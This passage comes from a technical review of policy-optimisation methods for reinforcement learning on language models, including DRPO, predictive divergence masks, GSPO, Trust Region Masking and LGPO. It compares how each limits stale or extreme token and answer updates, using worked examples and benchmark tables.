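| 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | **−0.5** |

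The negative weight in the last row reverses the update and pulls the probability back down. The method is called divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO).

An older method, simple policy optimisation (SPO), uses the same formula with the ratio's distance from 1 in place of |p − q|, which makes the weight extreme for low-probability tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.02, its ratio is 20. With a threshold of 0.2, SPO gives that token a weight of −94, while DRPO gives it 0.905. Low-probability tokens are common enough to matter, since 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less.

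Yao and colleagues compared the methods in six setups, using models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and both BF16 and FP8 precision. DRPO matched or beat the best other method in each. GRPO and SPO were generally unstable and often collapsed early under FP8. Training without a limit did well in some setups, but accuracy fell in three, including from 25% to 17% on Qwen3-4B-Base. A limit is therefore a sensible precaution, though not every run needs one.

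Part of DRPO's lead over DPPO came from how DPPO's threshold was tuned. On the 30B model in BF16, DPPO did best with a threshold of 0.15 but still trailed DRPO. With FP8 for both generation and training, DPPO did best with a threshold of 0.6 and matched DRPO. A good threshold therefore depends on the number format, and can be much higher than the values Qi and colleagues used.

Yao and colleagues believe the improvement comes from pulling tokens back, because a penalty applied only beyond DPPO's threshold worked about as well as one applied everywhere. This explanation is inconsistent with their reported setting of δ = 12.5. Because |p − q| can't exceed 1, every weight would lie between 0.92 and 1.08. No gradient would reverse, and the method would be almost the same as training without a limit.

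The value 12.5 may be the penalty coefficient, 1/(2δ). The threshold δ would then be 0.04, and gradients could reverse. The paper doesn't say this, so anyone reproducing the method should check the value in the released code.

### Predicting whether the divergence will grow

DPPO measures the size of the change from the distribution but still takes its direction from the sampled token's ratio. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, show that this can give the wrong answer. Suppose the policy has changed as follows, and the sampler drew token B in an above-average answer:

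| Token | Sampling policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The KL divergence is 0.21, above a threshold of 0.15. B's ratio is 1.2 and its advantage is positive, so DPPO removes the gradient. But raising B would take probability mostly from A, which has grown far too much. To first order, raising a token k changes the divergence in proportion to

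(pₖ − qₖ) − Σ pᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. For B this is 0.02 − 0.144, or about −0.12, so the update would bring the two policies closer together. The *predictive* mask uses the sign of this expression and would keep the gradient. With the two-outcome approximation, the expression always has the same sign as the ratio's distance from 1, so the refinement matters only for versions that follow more tokens.

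The two tests usually give the same decision. In 61 trials, Zhou and colleagues found an average of 1,435 tokens beyond the threshold per trial, and the tests differed on about 82 of them. The divergence then grew for 34.2% of the disputed tokens that the predictive test kept and 36.9% of those that DPPO's test kept. The predictive test did better in 38 of the 61 trials, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The difference is small partly because the gradients of all the other tokens in the batch also change a token's probability.

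In full training runs on three Qwen3 models, the predictive masks still scored higher than DPPO. Every method did worse with a tighter KL threshold of 0.05 than with 0.15, although Qi and colleagues had used 0.05 in their main runs. GRPO collapsed in both FP8 setups with the 30B model, while all the divergence-based masks stayed stable. This result agrees with the two earlier papers, but it is not an independent replication because all three papers share authors.

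## Controlling whole answers instead of single tokens

DPPO and the ordinary clip decide token by token which gradients to keep, while other methods make one decision for the whole answer. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) clips an answer according to the average change in its tokens' log-probabilities. Trust Region Masking drops an answer if the current and sampling policies differ too much at any position. Likelihood-gated policy optimisation (LGPO) drops answers that the current model already finds very likely, without using the sampling policy's probabilities.

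### The case for the whole answer

GRPO scores each complete answer once, but corrects for staleness and clips at every token. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues from the Qwen team (2025) argue that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole answer. They add that the importance weights used for this correction work only when averaged over many samples. GRPO draws only one token from each next-token distribution, so in their view its weights add noise instead of correcting for staleness.

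The second argument is too strong. A single token's ratio is noisy, but the update averages over the many thousands of tokens in a batch. A long answer is also a single sample, since the model will almost never write it twice. Rewarding the whole answer doesn't require a single weight for it either. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the advantage is also measured per token, the exact weight for a token is the product of the ratios up to that token.

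Compounding is the better reason to control whole answers, because a limit on single tokens cannot detect many small changes that multiply into a large one. Removing one token's gradient also doesn't correct the mismatched context of the tokens after it, so μ-GRPO drops the entire answer when it is below average and contains an extreme ratio.

### Why the raw product fails

The product of an answer's token ratios is too unstable to use as a weight for long answers. In the earlier 4,000-token example, it took values of 55 and 0.018. Clipping the product does not solve this, because no single limit suits answers of different lengths. An upper limit of 1.2 allows an average log-ratio per token of up to 0.0018 in a 100-token answer, but only 0.000046 in a 4,000-token one.

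Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, keep the product W but convert it into a gentler weight. For above-average answers it is

W² × e^(3(1 − W))

This weight is 1 when W = 1, 0.006 when W = 0.018 and almost zero when W = 55. VESPO therefore uses the product mainly to reduce the influence of answers whose probability has changed a lot.

### GSPO's geometric mean

GSPO takes the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens:

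s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T) = exp(average of ln ρ)

It then maximises the average over answers of

min( sA, clip(s, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) · A )

This is GRPO's rule with s in place of the token ratio. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, and clipping removes either the whole answer's gradient or none of it. Because averaging keeps s very close to 1, the clipping limits have to be narrow. The Qwen team used 0.9997 and 1.0004 for GSPO, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO.

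The same s can stand for very different changes in the answer's probability:

| Tokens in the answer | Product when s = 0.9997 | Product when s = 1.0004 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | **55** |

*ReSPO* (2026) criticises GSPO because a short answer and a much longer one can get equal weights even when their probabilities have changed by very different factors. GSPO's limit allows the largest changes in total probability for long answers, where the surrogate objective is least reliable.

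A weight so close to 1 also corrects very little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary test on Qwen3-30B-A3B that removed the weight and kept the clip. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit seems to come from dropping some answers rather than reweighting the rest.

### One extreme token among 1,000

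Suppose one token in a 1,000-token answer has risen in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, and the other 999 tokens each have a ratio of 1. The average log-ratio is 4.605/1,000, so s is 1.0046.

| Advantage | GRPO, extreme token | GRPO, other 999 tokens | GSPO, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | no gradient | weight 1 | no gradient |
| Negative | **weight 100** | weight 1 | weight 1.0046 |

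GSPO improves on GRPO in the second row. GRPO's clip never limits a large ratio when the advantage is negative, so one token can count as much as 100 others. GSPO reduces that token's influence to almost nothing.

The first row shows a drawback of GSPO, which discards 999 harmless tokens along with the extreme one. Averaging can also hide the extreme token. If the other 999 ratios were 0.9954 instead of 1, s would be almost exactly 1 and GSPO would keep the answer. Even with the others at 1, a single hundredfold increase stays below the upper limit once the answer is longer than about 11,500 tokens.

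### How GSPO performs

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with four updates per batch. GRPO needed routing replay to train normally. GSPO trained stably without it and reached higher scores with the same amount of computation. After each update, about 10% of the experts selected for the same answer changed. According to Zheng and colleagues, this makes token ratios fluctuate widely but hardly affects the likelihood of the whole answer.

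GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, removing their gradients, and still learned faster. The GSPO paper interprets this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. But GSPO also constrained the policy much more tightly, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that constraint from the effect of less noisy gradients. The Qwen team, which developed GSPO, returned to token-level weights in its later MiniRL experiments.

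GSPO's advantage was small in Shen and colleagues' tests, which averaged results across four mathematics benchmarks. They made eight updates per batch, so answers were up to seven updates old.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.6% | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 57.0% | 59.1% | **70.0%** |

These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, and VESPO is the researchers' own method. Still, the results for the largest model suggest that the geometric mean is not the best way to use whole-answer information.

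### The bounds behind Trust Region Masking

Trust Region Masking starts from the theory of guaranteed improvement. Li and colleagues bound the surrogate's error at each position by the product of two terms, the change in the next-token distribution and the change in the distribution over prefixes. In the classical bound, the prefix term grows in proportion to the number of tokens so far. But KL divergence adds up over positions, so by Pinsker's inequality the prefix term grows only with the square root of the position.

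If δ is the largest KL divergence after any prefix, the error is then at most

(4/3) × T^(3/2) × δ

as long as δ is no more than 2/T. If the divergence is concentrated at a few positions, the total over the whole answer is small and gives a tighter bound. The table compares the bounds for 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001.

| What the bound uses | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Classical argument | 1,677 |
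| Square-root growth of the prefix change | 35 |
| A total KL divergence of 0.01 per answer | 8.2 |
| A largest total variation distance of 0.005 per token and 0.05 per answer | 4.1 |

All four exceed the highest possible reward of 1. The square-root bound falls below it only if δ is less than about 0.000003.

### Dropping an answer for one bad position

The rule itself is simple. After the training software has computed the current policy's probabilities, it

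1. calculates the KL divergence from the sampling policy to the current policy at every position;
2. drops the answer if the largest of these values exceeds δ;
3. updates on the remaining answers with ordinary token ratios as weights, but still divides by the original number of answers.

The exact calculation requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. With 150,000 possible tokens and two bytes per number, storing them takes about 1.2 GB for a 4,096-token answer. Li and colleagues also offer a test, ½(ln ρ)², that needs less memory because it uses only the sampled tokens, but their guarantee does not cover it.

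With δ = 0.05, the extreme token from the GSPO example would not trigger the rule. If the other tokens at that position keep their relative probabilities, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a KL divergence of only 0.0095. A rise from 0.005 to 0.5 has the same ratio but a divergence of 0.66, so the rule would drop the answer. The rule therefore removes answers with large shifts of probability, but a rare token with a huge ratio can still keep its full weight.

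### What the guarantee requires

Li and colleagues argue that removing single tokens from the loss cannot restore the guarantee, because the two policies remain as far apart as before. They acknowledge that the same is true of removing whole answers. Their main guarantee requires the divergence to be at most δ after *every* prefix that could occur, not just the prefixes in the accepted answers.

The rule drops an answer only when this condition has failed, which means the bound no longer applies. Masking the answer does not restore the guarantee. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the share of accepted answers above 70% as a check on the condition, although a single rejected answer is enough to show that it has failed.

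They also prove a weaker result without this condition. The improvement is at least

masked surrogate − error on accepted answers − r − distance between the policies

where r is the share of rejected answers and the distance is the total variation distance over whole answers. If the rule rejects 30% of answers, the surrogate has to exceed 0.3 before anything is certain, even if the other two terms are zero.

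Long answers are also more likely to fail a limit on the maximum. If each token has a 0.01% chance of breaching the limit, independently of the others, about 90% of 1,000-token answers pass but only 37% of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues therefore suggest variants that use averages, such as the mean of |ρ − 1| over the answer. These remove most of the length bias but have weaker guarantees.

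### Experiments with answer masks

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, using different software for generation and training, and tested it on AIME 2025. Training was less stable with the ordinary clip than with token weights alone. Limiting either the largest KL divergence to 0.05 or the average to 0.001 stabilised training. Looser limits of 0.1 on the largest and 0.002 on the average failed separately but worked together, which suggests that isolated jumps and accumulated drift can both destabilise training. These thresholds are far above the values at which the bounds are informative, so the experiments support the mask as a practical filter but not as a guarantee. The experiments did not vary the age of the answers.

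In *CARM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the mask against several others. Their own method averages |ln ρ| instead of ln ρ, so that ratios of 10 and 0.1 no longer cancel. Such cancellation occurred in one 8,619-token answer, where the average of |ln ρ| was almost ten times the absolute value of the average of ln ρ, and no single token accounted for more than 0.43% of the total.

The table shows average scores over four benchmarks per column. All runs kept GRPO's clip.

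| Additional mask | Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | Qwen3.5-9B, mathematics | Qwen3.5-9B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| Single tokens (IcePop) | 36.9% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
| Largest divergence (Trust Region Masking) | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Geometric mean | 61.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Average size of log-ratios (CARM) | **63.5%** | **70.4%** | **68.3%** |

In mathematics, every whole-answer mask beat the token mask, which did worse than no additional mask. In programming, the token mask beat Trust Region Masking and matched the geometric mean. Masking whole answers is therefore not always better, and the choice of statistic matters as much as the choice between tokens and whole answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's mask also averages signed log-ratios, so opposite changes can cancel.

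*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest runs with stale answers. Its algorithm samples only one answer per problem, so it is not GRPO, but it also needs a rule for which old answers to trust. It drops an answer if the average two-outcome KL divergence over its tokens is too large. With this rule and a lag of about four updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates. Masking single tokens instead led to a collapse near update 1,200. With neither method, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, so this difference would not have appeared in a shorter trial.

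Hu and colleagues had earlier tried limits of 0.999 and 1.001 on the geometric mean, but these rejected up to 99% of the data and training collapsed. GSPO works with even narrower limits, perhaps because its clip acts only in the direction of the update. The Qwen team also usually recomputes the old probabilities with the training software, which keeps software differences out of the ratio.

### LGPO gates answers that are already likely

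*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separately tests the ratio's two functions in GRPO: weighting each token's gradient and determining when the clip removes that gradient. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on Countdown, where it combines given numbers to reach a target. With two updates per batch, removing the weight had almost no effect, but removing the clip made training unstable.

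LGPO therefore leaves out both and drops an answer if

average of ln p over its tokens > −0.15

where p is each token's probability under the *current* policy. The limit corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86. An answer with a typical probability of 0.90 contributes nothing, and one with 0.80 contributes its advantage times the ordinary gradient, without any ratio.

The motivation is a theorem about the cost of changing a probability. Moving a token's probability by a small amount d changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

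d² / (2p(1 − p))

For the same d, the divergence is about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. However, the theorem does not show that training produces the same d at both probabilities. If an update shifts a token's logit by Δz, then d is about p(1 − p)Δz, and the divergence becomes p(1 − p)(Δz)²/2. For equal logit shifts, confident tokens are therefore the least sensitive. Zhang and colleagues reply that Adam makes update size largely independent of gradient size, but Adam rescales updates per weight, not per token, so the case for the gate rests mainly on the experiments.

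### Tests of the gate

When the researchers dropped the same share of answers as LGPO but chose them at random, training collapsed within 100 steps, so learning from fewer answers does not by itself explain why LGPO works. Training also collapsed when they dropped only the likely answers with positive advantages. The gate must also keep the model from being penalised for confident wrong answers, possibly because these contain many correct steps.

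The gate also has to be strict. When the researchers applied it only some of the time, training collapsed, and it collapsed sooner the less often they applied it. Looser thresholds led to early collapse, while stricter ones slowed learning before training became unstable. A threshold of −0.15 worked for both models and both tasks in the study, but the models had only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

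On mathematics, with four updates per batch, LGPO averaged 26.0% on the larger model and 34.0% on the smaller one, compared with 25.5% and 33.0% for GRPO. An epoch took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37 because LGPO does not need to recompute the old probabilities. Systems that already use the sampler's probabilities would save less time.

The gate can also act when each batch gets only one update, which leaves the clip inactive. In this setting, GRPO improved at first on Countdown and then collapsed within 800 steps, while LGPO remained stable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the inactive clip. However, other GRPO runs with a single update per batch were stable, and these experiments did not rule out the mismatch between generation and training software as a cause.

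LGPO kept entropy higher than GRPO did in the main Countdown and mathematics runs, which used two and four updates per batch. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy. With 16 updates per batch, the order was reversed:

| Method on Countdown, 16 updates per batch | Final reward | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.66 | 2.21 |
| LGPO | **0.76** | 0.80 |
| LGPO with GRPO's ratio and clip | 0.70 | 1.64 |

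GRPO's entropy had become too high in this setting, so the gate seems to moderate entropy rather than simply raise it. This setting also had the greatest staleness in the study, with answers up to 15 updates old. Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to fail at some larger number of updates.

Very old answers may cause trouble because, as training makes an old mistake less likely, the answers containing it also become less likely and pass the gate more easily. In the earlier example from μ-GRPO, a token's probability fell from 0.20 to 0.00001. GRPO's usual clip would remove this token's gradient, but LGPO would keep it with a weight of 1 if the answer passed the gate.

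### Is the gate a trust region?

The gate is not a trust region in the strict sense, although Zhang and colleagues call it a soft one. A trust region is a neighbourhood of the sampling policy, and the gate uses no information about that policy. It treats two answers with an average log-probability of −0.20 the same, even if their averages under the sampling policy were −0.21 and −2. The gate also does not limit how far a single update can move the policy.

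The gate limits training on answers the model is already confident about. The experiments show that it can replace the clip when answers are fairly fresh, so stable training does not always need an explicit limit on the distance between the policies. They don't show that training can be stable without any restraint. A similar objective with no ratio, clip or gate collapsed after 120 to 180 steps, and a sufficiently strong penalty for moving away from the reference model stabilised it.

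How much clipping a run needs also depends on the size of its updates. When the researchers stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, training reached a reward of 0.73 after 300 steps without clipping and 0.74 with it.

### What each method discards and misses

| | GSPO | Trust Region Masking | LGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to drop an answer | average log-ratio has moved too far in the update's direction | one position has changed too much | current policy finds the answer too likely |
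| Data discarded | 1.6% of tokens on Countdown | depends on δ and rises with length | 24.7% of tokens on Countdown |
| Main bias | weight differs from the true product, by more for long answers | favours short answers; token weights ignore the prefix | no correction for old answers; ignores confident ones |
| One bad token | weight diluted, but the token may go unnoticed | caught if it moves enough probability | usually unnoticed, with a weight of 1 |

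LGPO discards less useful training data than its total number of dropped tokens suggests. Almost half of the dropped tokens had zero advantage and would have taught the model nothing. Dropped tokens from below-average answers made up 11.1% of all tokens, and those from above-average answers made up only 1.5%.

A single very unlikely token can even get an answer through LGPO's gate. An answer with an average log-probability of −0.14 would normally be dropped as too likely. But if one of its 1,000 tokens instead had a probability of one in a million, the average would fall to about −0.154 and the answer would pass. Trust Region Masking would reject the same answer if the sampler had given that token a high probability.
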